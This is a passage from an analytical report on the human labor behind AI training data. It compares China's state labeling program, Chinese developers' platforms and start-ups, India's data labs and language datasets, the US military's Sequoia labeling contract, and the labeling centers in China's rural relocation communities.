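By the end of June 2026, the seven original pilot cities had labeled more than 119 petabytes of data and employed about 140,000 people in labeling. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) Both figures come from the NDA, through Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The national totals have grown very fast:

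| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 petabytes | Hoffman |
| September 2025 | – | over 500 petabytes | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| End of March 2026 | – | about 980 petabytes or less | calculated from Xinhua's growth figure |
| End of June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 petabytes | Xinhua |

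The first row is an NDA figure that Hoffman (2026) quotes in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*. Between March and June 2026, the country apparently added about 590 petabytes, more than the total the NDA's director had reported the previous September. People probably didn't collect and label that much in three months. Hoffman notes that the national dataset platform began trial operation on April 29, so part of the increase may be existing data newly entered in a catalogue. State-owned firms also have an accounting reason to turn records into datasets, because Chinese companies have been able to list data as an asset since 2024. The commission found that some do so to make their finances look stronger.

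The data labeled in the seven cities is less than 8% of the national total of 1,565 petabytes, even if all of it counts toward that total. So those 140,000 people did not handle most of the national data.

Petabytes are also a strange unit for measuring human judgment. The 119 petabytes average about 850 gigabytes per worker. At 2 gigabytes an hour, that is about 425 hours of high-definition video, which a person could plausibly go through with the help of software. But someone writing 2,000 English words a day produces only about 12 kilobytes, and would need around 190,000 years to write 850 gigabytes of text. The labeled data must therefore be mostly video, images, sensor readings and similar material, and the total presumably includes the recordings themselves, with the labels taking up very little of the space.

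The size of a dataset in bytes is a poor measure of how much useful training material it contains. If a hard legal problem of the kind American vendors sell, with a few contracts, a question, an answer and a rubric, takes up 100 kilobytes, then one hour of video takes up as much space as 20,000 such problems. The simulated workplaces in APEX-Agents contained about 5,500 files, or 5.5 gigabytes at an assumed average of one megabyte per file. The seven cities have labeled over 20 million times as much data.

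The headcount is more informative because it at least measures labor. The seven cities have roughly 17 to 35 times as many workers as Mercor's payments to experts could employ full time, assuming the cities' workers are also full-time. But the figure counts a doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis the same as a teenager who outlines traffic cones. Judging the program's value for frontier AI would require knowing how many hours people with professional training worked and how many of their tasks passed quality checks.

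Counting datasets has a different weakness. Under technical standards from August 2025, which Hoffman describes, a dataset counts as high-quality only if it improves a model's performance. Taken literally, this is the same demanding test that Chinese developers apply when they train a model with and without a vendor's data. The national count rose by about 85,000 in a year, or more than 230 datasets a day, so it seems unlikely that anyone ran this test on each one.

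The NDA appears to know this. At the October meeting, its deputy director Xia Bing told the pilot cities to judge their work by results in actual use. The NDA also plans to track what happens to datasets that pass a quality assessment, which suggests that some datasets in the catalogue have not passed one.

### Material for factories, cars and robots

Most of the data sought under the program would not go into a frontier language model. The June plan lists 19 sectors and five newer fields: drones and other low-flying aircraft, robots, self-driving vehicles, ocean technology and biological manufacturing. It has no separate category for general-purpose language models. *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing* (Tang, 2026) describes the industry ministry's parallel effort for manufacturing data.

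The government is giving special attention to data for robots. Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026) reports that the NDA's director, Liu Liehong, gave a speech on robot datasets in May. A list of datasets sought by Beijing's city government, 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), opens with requests for first-person videos of hands handling objects and for force readings from robot grippers. One entry requires 99% labeling accuracy. Zheng reports an industry view that a general robot model needs tens of millions of hours of good data from the physical world, while only about 500,000 hours existed worldwide at the start of 2026.

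A state with thousands of factories and cheap floor space is well placed to collect data for training robots, because it can put a robot arm in a warehouse and pay someone to guide it all day. That could give China an advantage in robotics, but it would be little evidence of whether Chinese models can match the best American ones at writing software or legal memos.

Hu explains the choice of priorities by arguing that general-purpose models are becoming more alike, so a company now stands out by combining a model with data that only it has. By this reasoning, the government doesn't need the best general model and can aim to use a good enough one in more places. This strategy is coherent and quite different from the race to the frontier that Wang described to the US Congress.

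The boundary is not sharp, however. For example, a Changsha engineer who diagnoses crane faults might mark which sensor readings came before a breakdown, which helps train a model to predict crane breakdowns. If the same engineer wrote up a puzzling fault as a problem, with the repair records and a rubric for the diagnosis, the result could help train a general-purpose model to reason about machines. State-owned firms employ many people with this sort of knowledge, and a government can reach them without recruiting them one by one, which Mercor has to do. The government would still need someone to request the second kind of work and tell good problems from bad ones.

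Some workers in the industry already grade the output of general models. Zheng describes a new employee at a Zhejiang company who scores AI-generated videos on camera movement, lighting and whether objects obey the laws of physics. DeepSeek's founder has said that half of the company's core researchers are labeling data. DeepSeek presumably uses such scarce staff for this because it can't get the same quality from a base in a pilot city, or doesn't want to seek it there.

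### The state's role in China and the United States

Wu and colleagues find that the United States and China both treat AI as strategic but intervene at different points. American administrations subsidized chip factories and restricted chip sales to China, but left labeling to companies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set wage rules for the factories it subsidized, but nobody extended similar rules to data labelers. In China, the central government promoted labeling as part of its digital economy strategy from 2017, and local governments helped run labeling sites.

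The work also travels differently. American companies often send simple labeling to poorer countries through online platforms and outsourcing firms. Chinese companies on the east coast send theirs to inland provinces such as Guizhou and Shanxi, which Wu and colleagues call "inland-sourcing". Subsidies are one reason and data controls are another. Their informants spoke of "double walls" that kept foreign data out and Chinese data in. (The 2025 opinions nevertheless encourage Chinese companies to take on labeling work from abroad.)

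A technology journalist told Wu and colleagues that AI development, now under the State Council's direct coordination, was "China's Manhattan Project". The comparison seems overstated for labeling, at least, because the Manhattan Project had a single command and an enormous budget, while the main labeling document includes no budget and leaves most of the work to cities. Wu and colleagues also call China the largest producer of data, but the statistic they cite puts it at 10.5% of the world's data in 2022, below its share of the world's population.

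Their fieldwork is hard to replace, but it is getting old. They finished eight of the eleven site visits by 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the rest before the NDA named its first pilot cities. Their work therefore describes the local arrangements on which the national program was built, but doesn't show what the program changed. For the American half of the comparison, they relied on other people's publications.

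Even so, Wu and colleagues found that large Chinese companies used their own bases mainly to protect confidential data, a concern Scale's customers shared. These bases often cost more than outside contractors, even after the subsidies. At one base, the local government paid for a secure room with surveillance equipment, where workers handled the most sensitive material. One company also reported accuracy of 97 to 98% at its own bases, well above most of its contractors. Wu and colleagues attribute this to close contact between the base and headquarters.

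The NDA is now moving in the opposite direction, toward shared platforms, common standards and a national catalogue. At the October meeting, it told the pilot cities to survey the companies they work with and map which datasets those companies will need, soon and further ahead. Taking part is probably harmless for a crane maker and may bring it useful data. A frontier developer, however, would be telling the government, and perhaps its competitors, what its next model is supposed to do.

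## Where Chinese AI developers get their expert data

A Chinese developer that wants to keep its plans private can get expert data without a government program. It can have its own researchers make the data, hire labelers as staff, run a platform where professionals take on tasks after work, or buy it from a start-up or a foreign vendor. Alibaba appears to have tried nearly all of these.

### What Lambert heard in Beijing

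Nathan Lambert, who wrote the post-training textbook, visited most of China's leading developers in the spring of 2026 and published *Notes from inside China's AI labs* in May. He had heard that OpenAI and Anthropic pay more than $10 million for some individual environments, and he wanted to know whether Chinese developers bought the same ones or had domestic suppliers. The researchers told him that China had a data industry, but its quality was relatively poor. They said it was often better to make data and environments in-house, and they spent a good deal of their own time doing so. Lambert adds that bigger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can have labeling teams to support the researchers.

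This fits the remark by DeepSeek's founder that half of the company's core researchers label data. Poor quality may not be the only reason, though, as Lambert also describes a general preference for owning technology. Meituan, a food delivery company, trains its own large language models, where a similar American company would buy the service. A company with that preference might build its own environments even if it could buy good ones.

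The researchers who do this work are mostly young computer scientists. According to Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), an account of the same trip, many are PhD students on internships of one or two years, with full access to data and computing power. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that Chinese developers asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American developers. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years when only postings that give a number are counted. These researchers can build good coding environments because they know software work. Few are likely to have negotiated the sale of a company, so the in-house approach probably works much better for code than for law or banking.

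Lambert's evidence is limited. In Beijing he visited five companies and Tsinghua University in 36 hours. Many of the conversations were off the record, and he doesn't say which companies complained about data or what they had bought. Another member of the trip warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the people they met were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". An employee of one of the companies wrote in reply to Lambert's post that he had missed the rivalry between Chinese developers, perhaps because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor.

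That reply had nothing to do with data. Hosts who wanted to impress a foreigner had little reason to criticize their own country's suppliers and may have had a reason not to mention foreign ones. Forbes put the six largest Chinese developers' spending with American data vendors at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. If that is roughly right, these companies are willing to buy data when they think it is good.

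### Labelers on the staff

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has a department called AI Data that handles almost every stage of data work. In a March 2026 recruitment notice for interns, a Tencent subsidiary lists the department's tasks as scraping, cleaning, labeling, buying, synthesizing and checking data for pretraining and post-training large models. The department also runs the evaluations that guide further improvement. One opening is for interns to sort and assess 3D models.

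The people who find a weakness in the model therefore work in the same department as the people who label or buy the data to fix it. When the department does the labeling itself, it can keep the data request secret and change the labeling instructions quickly.

The press has described a few people in such jobs. China Daily interviewed Cui Xian, a 23-year-old finance graduate in Shenzhen who worked as a data annotation specialist at a major technology company. Cui gave a model complex questions it couldn't yet answer, then evaluated and guided its responses. Caixin Global's *AI Anxiety in China Fuels a Gold Rush in Job Training* (2026) features Liu Haolun, a recent graduate in 3D character art who paid 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) for an AI course and then became an AI trainer at a top internet company. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology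 company and found that the real job was teaching a model to write them. Xu says in Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* that writing the scripts herself was often faster.

Three people are too few to generalize from, but these three have far less experience than the professionals who built APEX-Agents for Mercor. A bright finance graduate can find questions that a model gets wrong, but it takes longer to learn what a senior banker would object to in an answer that looks right. Cui has already left for graduate school, taking with him whatever he had learned about writing good questions.

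### Xpert and Siriser

ByteDance launched a platform called Xpert in 2025 to reach more experienced people, and Alibaba followed with Siriser in January 2026. Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, interviewed people who work on such platforms. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) summarizes the outlet's report and adds details from the platforms' terms. Siriser recruits teachers, mechanical engineers and composers, among others. Xpert says it has more than 50,000 experts, including writers and therapists, but this number, like Mercor's five million, doesn't show how many do any work.

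In a typical task, a professional takes a piece of work from their own field, supplies the materials and explains how an experienced person would approach it. This is much closer to what Mercor sells than to image labeling, such as drawing boxes around cars. An architect in Shenzhen, whom Rest of World calls Cuicui, works in the evenings on another platform, TalentsAI, where she shows a model how to write building proposals and analyze whether a project will be profitable. Other assignments include drafting legal advice and giving tasks to a software agent.

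The pay is far lower. Tasks generally pay 100 to 500 yuan, or about $15 to $75, and can take several hours. Someone who spends three hours on a 500-yuan task earns about $25 an hour, a third of the lowest rate in Mercor's expert range. A Chinese report from December 2025 gave somewhat higher rates for specialist finance, law and medical work on Xpert, at 300 to 1,000 yuan a task.

ByteDance and Alibaba already have access to cheap professional labor, which they found without the National Data Administration (NDA). Both companies' platforms opened before the NDA published even a draft of its plan to involve industry experts in labeling. The plan may still help them recruit, for example if employers come to see such work as respectable.

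Xpert doesn't seem to be short of workers either. The December report described people who saw several tasks listed, opened the page and found that others had already taken them. One participant who did basic labeling made 800 to 1,200 yuan a month at roughly 80 yuan an hour, or only 10 to 15 hours of paid work. Basic labeling may be more crowded than legal work, but if people are competing for tasks, sending more graduates to the platform would mainly leave more people waiting for work.

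The platforms keep broad rights over what they receive. Under Siriser's user agreement of June 17, 2026, Alibaba and its partners may adapt, publish and sell the work and train models on it, without asking the contributor again or paying more. Alibaba could therefore become a data vendor, although selling good tasks to competitors would help their models. Both platforms also decide whether a submission is good enough to pay for.

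Contributors may not always own the material they submit. Cuicui said that every task "has to come from my actual work", and a building proposal can contain information that belongs to an employer or a client. The people Rest of World interviewed asked for anonymity partly because they feared how their employers would react. Foreign vendors face the same risk, but Mercor's teams in APEX-Agents avoided it by inventing the client and all the files, which is slower and costs more.

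### UniPat and Humanlaya

Some of the newest suppliers are start-ups run by people who used to train models. Li Kuan, who worked on post-training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning at Alibaba's Tongyi lab in 2025, founded UniPat at the end of that year. UniPat designs realistic tests for AI models and makes detailed training data. In September 2026 Alibaba was about to lead a $300 million investment in UniPat at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Tencent and Sequoia China taking part, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, which cited Bloomberg. The terms could still change.

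UniPat's products depend on human labor to very different degrees. *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes four of them:

| Product | What the model has to do | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly-SWEBench | fix code or add features in real GitHub projects, with new tasks every month | checks on the finished code |
| EvoCode-Bench | work through many rounds of changing requirements in one workspace | the results of successive rounds |
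| Echo | give probabilities for events that have not happened yet | what later happens |
| ExpertEval | handle cases from medicine, finance and law | expert-written rubrics |

Echo needs almost no labelers. The model makes a forecast, and the eventual outcome becomes the training signal, a method UniPat calls "Train-on-Future". In a one-week trial, UniPat let five of its agents bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, and four made money. This isn't strong evidence of skill, because if each agent had an even chance of finishing ahead, at least four of the five would do so almost 19% of the time, and more often if they tended to make the same bets.

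ExpertEval is the product most like the American vendors' work. It contains 3,213 expert cases in 207 scenarios, with an average of 21.83 criteria per question, or about 70,000 criteria in total. The rubrics also deduct points for "critical negatives", errors that look reasonable but would have serious consequences in practice. If each case took ten hours, including review, the whole set would take about 32,000 hours, or 16 people working for a year. Xpert's 50,000 experts could do that work in about 40 minutes each, so a shortage of professionals can't be limiting products like this.

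UniPat argues to investors that better supervision can replace some computing power, which Chinese developers lack. This is plausible, since a model graded on a detailed rubric may need fewer attempts to learn a task. Generating and grading those attempts still takes chips, but even a modest saving would be valuable to a company that has few. Huxiu reports UniPat's statement that small models improved clearly on several professional tasks after training with expert rubrics, but gives no figures.

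Alibaba's investment could also put off other customers, as Meta's stake in Scale did. The stake here would be much smaller, at roughly 12% if the valuation includes the $300 million from Alibaba and its partners, and Tencent's participation might reassure some buyers. Huxiu raises a different concern, that a company has a conflict of interest if it helps train a model and then grades it.

Humanlaya is less well documented. Osawa, in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, reports that a Chinese start-up reached that value on just $30 million in orders. The article concerns both Humanlaya and UniPat, and since UniPat's reported valuation is $2.5 billion, the $1 billion company is probably Humanlaya. (UniPat could also have passed through $1 billion on the way up.)

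Investors valued the unidentified company at about 33 times its orders, while Mercor's $20 billion valuation is about ten times its annualized June revenue. The unidentified company's orders were less than 5% of what Mercor took in during the first half of 2026. The smaller company's investors were evidently paying for the business they expected it to have in a few years, because its existing business could not justify the price.

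### A weak industry or a young one

The complaints Lambert heard could mean China lacks people who can turn a developer's problem into good tasks and catch the bad ones. American founders described the same shortage to Barber and Denain. A shortage in China would explain why Chinese researchers do so much of the work themselves. It would also explain how a platform can have 50,000 experts while its users report too few tasks, since someone has to design each project before the experts can start.

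But the industry may be too new to judge. When Lambert visited, Siriser was about four months old and UniPat was perhaps six months old. Dimension Capital, an American venture capital firm that toured Chinese AI companies in 2026, wrote to its investors that a new group of Chinese data companies had moved beyond ordinary labeling. By Huxiu's account of the letter, most of these companies were less than two years old and a few had passed $100 million in revenue. Huxiu doesn't name those few, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the excitement over $30 million in orders. Huxiu also reports that American developers have begun to cite UniPat's tests in their model reports, which would be a better sign of quality than any valuation.

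The two explanations overlap a good deal, because people learn to manage this work by doing it. Li Kuan learned what useful training data looks like at Alibaba, and more people with that experience can leave to start companies now that investors will fund them. Youth seems a slightly better explanation. The best reason to doubt this is the money that reportedly goes abroad, which Forbes estimates at $500 million a year, more than 16 times the $30 million in orders. The buyers have funds and are open to outside suppliers, yet in 2026 they were apparently still sending most of that business to American ones.

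If the industry is merely young, more of this spending should move to Chinese vendors over the next year or two. If the spending doesn't move, and DeepSeek's researchers are still labeling data in 2028, the shortage of managers will look more serious. A government fund could speed up the hiring of experts in either case, but would do less to produce people like Li.

### Is there a link to the pilot cities?

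Tencent is one possible link between the state program and a leading developer. The subsidiary that advertised the AI Data internships hires for them through a branch in Chengdu and also has offices in Hefei and Haikou. All three are pilot cities. Since the department supplies data for Tencent's large models, some of the labor behind these models probably comes from a pilot city.

However, that is weak evidence for the program's influence. Tencent set up the subsidiary in 2016, eight years before the NDA chose its first cities, and it has other offices, including in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Chengdu has large universities and lower wages than Shenzhen, so Tencent would have good reasons to hire there anyway. Baidu's base in Xinyu also opened four years before the city joined the program. Stronger evidence would be a contract, subsidy or shared project that changed what a developer trained on.

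The pilot cities also gain little from their location. Wu, Denain and Ho found that 93% of the job postings with a stated location at six leading Chinese developers were for Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, none of which was among the first seven pilot cities. Labelers can work remotely, but the preference for in-house work suggests that developers want them close to the researchers. Many inland centers were also built with a different goal, which was to create jobs. An essay in Sixth Tone describes workers sorting and tagging images, audio and text at centers in communities where the government had resettled people under its anti-poverty campaigns. Such a center can meet its employment goal without any contact with the researchers who train a frontier model.

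Lambert's hosts often mentioned government interest or help, but gave too little detail for him to say what it amounted to. He saw no sign that senior officials influenced technical decisions about the models. He thinks the government most likely helps with things like permits, and he describes Beijing neighborhoods competing to house the companies' offices.

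## Public programs in India, the United States and other countries

Other governments support data labeling less than China's does, and they focus on different parts of the work. India trains workers and collects speech in languages that have little text on the web. The US government mostly buys labels for its own military and intelligence agencies.

### India's data labs

India's IT industry employs about six million people, so the country has plenty of potential labelers. That figure comes from a minister's reply to parliament, which the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI program, began in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion for five years, about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. According to Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*, 44% of the budget is for computing power, 8.5% for skills and just under 2% for a national dataset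 platform.

Part of the skills budget pays for data labs in smaller cities. The first 27 are at centers of NIELIT, a government institute for electronics and IT training, in places such as Leh, Kohima and Gorakhpur. IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, offers four courses there: data annotation, data curation and data science, at 120 hours each, and basic AI, at 90 hours. NIELIT's *India AI Labs* gives a target of 10,800 people trained over three years, or 400 per lab.

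*IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities* (Bose, 2025) reports that a lab can receive up to ₹6.9 million over the three years. That comes to about ₹17,000, or $190, per trainee. Mercor pays an expert about that much for two hours of work, at $100 an hour. All 27 labs together would cost about $2.1 million, less than 0.2% of the mission's budget.

By July 2026 the labs had trained more than 2,500 students, nearly a quarter of the target, and the government was setting up another 188 labs. A week later, a second minister told parliament that the government had approved 543 labs at polytechnics and industrial training institutes, as ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). In December 2025 the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), had put the number of approved institutes at 174.

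Approval is an early step. In January 2026 the Press Information Bureau (2026) listed 65 planned labs in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Only three existed, two at NIELIT centers and one set up by an industry partner.

If all 543 labs trained people at the rate planned for the first 27, they would produce about 72,000 graduates a year, a large workforce for simple labeling. But 120 hours of training, or three weeks of full-time study, won't teach a recent school leaver to write a legal task that a leading model fails. The published plans for the labs cover courses and equipment but not orders for labeling work, so the graduates have to find a company that wants labels.

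### AIKosh

The mission's dataset platform, AIKosh, opened in March 2025. Ministries, universities and companies can upload datasets and models, but individuals can't. Students, researchers and developers can download the datasets and models. The contributor decides whether a dataset is open to everyone, needs approval for each download or stays private.

| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
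|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | over 300 | over 80 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |

The February figures come from the Press Information Bureau and the rest from Sachdeva. The number of datasets has grown about 46-fold, but downloads average only four per dataset or model and two per registered user. These averages can mislead, since one download by a serious developer may matter more than many by curious students. Sachdeva points out that the ministry set no targets and that there is no data on whether the material has been useful to anyone.

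Sarvam AI, a start-up that has built models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters with the mission's support, is the most likely serious user of AIKosh. Sachdeva writes that Sarvam and BharatGen, another Indian developer, have trained models on AIKosh data, but names no dataset and cites no source. Sarvam also contributes data to the platform, so some of what it uses may have been its own.

AIKosh seems mainly to gather datasets that institutions already had. This saves developers time and money, but it doesn't pay anyone to write new examples or grade answers.

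The government is also working on ways to share more sensitive data. In July 2026 it was considering a pilot "data trust" at IIT Hyderabad, an engineering university. The trust would hold sector-specific datasets under fixed conditions of use. Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reports that the idea came from industry. At the end of October the IT ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Both could matter in medicine or finance, where institutions have good reasons not to publish their records.

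### Bhashini and its volunteers

Bhashini, the government's language technology program, comes closer to organizing human work. It started with no digital data for many Indian languages. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, told a conference on December 3, 2026 that people in the field had described pictures aloud and translated the descriptions, according to Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026).

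Much of the collecting since then has relied on volunteers. Through Bhasha Daan, or "language donation", anyone can add or check text and speech online and earn a badge. Bhashini's *Bhasha Daan* page lists between 3,153 and 7,795 participants for each of the program's four tracks in an undated count, very few for a country of 1.4 billion. Another group of contributors to the program, called Samudaye, has more than 10,000 members, according to Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors*.

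Nag said that people keep contributing once they see a benefit. Bhashini therefore builds a service, such as a job search in a local language, collects data to improve it, and asks for more data once people start using it. State governments also run their own campaigns, some of them paid. Goa's chief minister launched one for Konkani, the state's main language.

Language experts, rather than volunteers, produce Bhashini's most careful data. LDC-IL, a public consortium for Indian language data, describes three classes of data. Experts following strict guidelines produce the best class, which includes all the data good enough for benchmarks. The second class is model output that people have corrected, which is faster to make but can carry over the model's biases. The third class is crowdsourced and includes Bhasha Daan material.

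The best-documented dataset that Bhashini has paid for is IndicVoices, from AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras. Two philanthropies also supported it, according to AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025). The team recorded 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 22 languages, an average of 27 minutes each. Only 9% of the speech is read aloud, and most of the rest is unscripted. By the time the research paper *IndicVoices* (2024) came out, the team had transcribed 1,639 of those hours, with a median of 73 hours per language.

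Transcription takes more labor than recording. If an hour of speech takes six hours to transcribe and check, the remaining 5,700 hours would need about 34,000 hours of work, or 17 people for a year. The data labs could easily supply these workers. Some labs are in Imphal, Jammu and Srinagar, where people speak Manipuri, Dogri and Kashmiri. An outside vendor would struggle to find transcribers for these three of the 22 languages.

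IndicVoices is open-source, according to Inc42's *IIT-Madras’ AI4Bharat Unveils IndicVoices, Offers Access To 7,300 Hours Of Speech Datasets*, so Google and OpenAI can train on it as easily as Sarvam can. Indian developers get better speech recognition than they could have built alone, but gain no lead over foreign developers. That may suit the Indian government, since a Konkani speaker who wants to search for jobs by phone has little reason to care who trained the model.

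Germany supports this kind of work abroad, with even less prospect of a national advantage. BMZ Digital's *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a policy report on Indian voice technology, thanks both Bhashini and FAIR Forward, a German development aid project. One chapter covers how to sustain open-source infrastructure, which is difficult when nobody can charge for the data.

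### The US military's labeling contract

The US federal government has little reason to train labelers for American AI developers, which already buy human data from vendors on a large scale. Its own problem is labeling huge numbers of satellite and aerial images that most labelers are not allowed to see.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes these images for the military and the intelligence agencies. Its Maven program uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects. To train a model that can recognize a type of aircraft, people first have to mark that aircraft in many images.

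NGA buys this labor through a contract called Sequoia. It awarded the contract on September 25, 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, with a ceiling of $708.3 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports a three-year ordering period with an option for four more years. NGA officials consider Sequoia the US government's largest labeling project so far, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025). But the agency orders work as needed and may spend much less than the ceiling.

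Sequoia's ceiling averages about $101 million a year over seven years, about four times the $24 million that NGA agreed to pay Scale AI in July 2024 for a year of Maven labeling. That is still small for the industry. Mercor took in almost as much in the first half of 2026 as Sequoia could pay out in all seven years. If each labeler costs $150,000 a year with overheads, $101 million would employ about 670 people, compared with 140,000 in China's first seven pilot cities.

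The workers are expensive partly because of secrecy. Enabled Intelligence does all its labeling in-house and sends none of it abroad, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. In its undated job advertisement *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, the company asked for US citizens eligible for a Top Secret/SCI clearance, which gives access to some of the most closely held intelligence. Applicants only had to be eligible for the clearance, and the job included unclassified data, so some people labeling for Sequoia may not be cleared. Much of the work is clearly sensitive, though, since NGA (2024) posted the full tender only on a classified website.

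To find enough people, Enabled Intelligence recruits workers whom other employers tend to overlook. About 60% of its more than 130 employees are neurodivergent, a term that includes autistic people. With the disability nonprofit Melwood, it runs a boot camp in labeling geospatial images, and graduates may get a security clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence Plans to Hire and Train 100 Neurodiverse AI Data Analysts* (2024). Melwood (2025) expects the contract to create up to 100 jobs for people with disabilities.

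The company waited to hire for the contract until it was certain. It then doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told Observer about contacting people on the waiting list to ask, "can you start on Tuesday?" Some of the new employees came through Melwood's programs, so training could come before the job here too. But a likely employer helped set up the boot camp, whereas graduates of India's labs mostly have to find an employer themselves.

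Sequoia probably does little for frontier language models. It covers some language processing, but most of its publicly described labels are for computer vision, and a developer can't use labels on secret images to train a public chatbot. Commercial vendors don't depend on the money either. Scale's $24 million contract was worth less than 3% of its 2024 revenue.

In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale a separate, larger contract, worth $500 million, to help sift through data and assist in decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). This contract appears to be more for using AI than for labeling data to train it.

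### Data as a "national strategic asset"

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins a section on scientific datasets with the sentence "High-quality data has become a national strategic asset" (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The section's complaint is that other countries, including adversaries, have moved ahead in collecting scientific data. Out of context, the sentence could be mistaken for a reason to organize labelers.

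To address that complaint, the administration wants minimum quality standards for biological, chemical and other scientific data used in training, and secure computing environments in which AI can work with restricted federal data. It also proposes to explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands. None of the section's actions involves recruiting or paying people to label data. The plan's chapter on workers is about learning to use AI and retraining people who lose their jobs to it.

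In November 2025 President Trump also ordered the government to build a platform for using its data in AI research. BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data* quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, on the need for datasets held across the national laboratories. The National Science Foundation will fund national systems for sharing scientific data among researchers, through a program it links to the plan.

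This resembles one of Alexandr Wang's requests to Congress, that it open government records to AI systems. It may well be the better use of public money. Developers can buy more graded answers themselves, but no vendor can produce decades of national laboratory measurements by hiring people. Paying for labelers would also be an odd exception to the plan's stated general preference for innovation led by the private sector.

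### Who gets the benefit

| Program | What the government supplies | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|
| India's data labs | Training | Whoever later employs the graduates |
| AIKosh | A platform and rules for access | The institution that uploads it |
| Bhasha Daan | A platform for volunteers | Nobody exclusively; the repository is open |
| IndicVoices | Most or part of the funding | Nobody exclusively; the dataset is open |
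| Sequoia | Demand, and wages through the contract | US military and intelligence agencies, in practice |
| AI Action Plan | Access to scientific data | The public or the agency, depending on the dataset |

NGA's public notices for Sequoia don't include the terms on data rights, but secrecy alone would stop the contractor from reselling most of the labels. The Indian government, by contrast, pays for the training at its labs and has no claim on anything the graduates make.

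When a graduate in Gorakhpur labels data for an American vendor, the graduate earns a wage, India earns foreign currency, and an American developer gets the data. An Indian developer gains nothing unless the vendor sells it the same data, and it may be worse off because it has to compete with much richer buyers for the same workers. An early example of an American developer using foreign data labor is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which relied partly on Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors.

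Export work could still help a country's developers later, if people learned how to run data projects and then started companies at home. China's UniPat is a hopeful example, but its founder learned the business at Alibaba, on a team that trained models. A labeler who follows instructions from abroad sees the task and perhaps a quality score, but rarely learns whether the data improved the model.

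The Indian government could keep more of the benefit by ordering data for Indian models itself, much as NGA orders labels for Maven, but those models could use only a limited amount. By July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had approved 9.3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, for 237 projects. That equals about 1,060 chips running for a year, or between four and five per project. A few model developers presumably get far more than the average, but at this scale they could not train on the output of 72,000 new labelers a year. Most of the labelers who found work would therefore probably be working for foreign customers.

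## Recruitment, pay and working conditions

India's data labs train people but mostly leave them to find an employer. Many of China's inland labeling centers instead began with a technology company that had work to place and a local official who needed jobs for existing residents.

### Mothers in the relocation communities

Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* draws on five years of research on these centers by Xia Bingqing of East China Normal University and a co-author. Xia also co-wrote *Global data empires*, so the two accounts probably share some fieldwork. The government had moved mountain villages into apartment blocks in the valley as part of its campaign against poverty. The villagers no longer had land, their old skills were worth little, and young adults were leaving. The phrase one community secretary, the local official in charge, repeated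 most often was "We have to keep people here."

In 2018 this secretary began negotiating with a large technology company, which the researchers call B-Tech. They agreed on the usual exchange of free space for local jobs, but the community insisted that priority go to "women in difficult circumstances", meaning those who had little schooling, were middle-aged or had children to look after. The secretary often served as a center's legal representative. He picked "the young person who had studied best" as manager and recruited the other workers nearby.

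This kind of recruitment costs a company very little, and the workers have few other employers to leave for. The managers knew when each worker's children got out of school, whose eyes were inflamed and who had a bedridden mother-in-law. In busy periods they put people with fewer family duties into high-output teams and gave mothers simpler tasks. A project manager at a major technology company said the company had spent years developing algorithms to divide up the work, but found that the local managers did it more accurately and much more cheaply.

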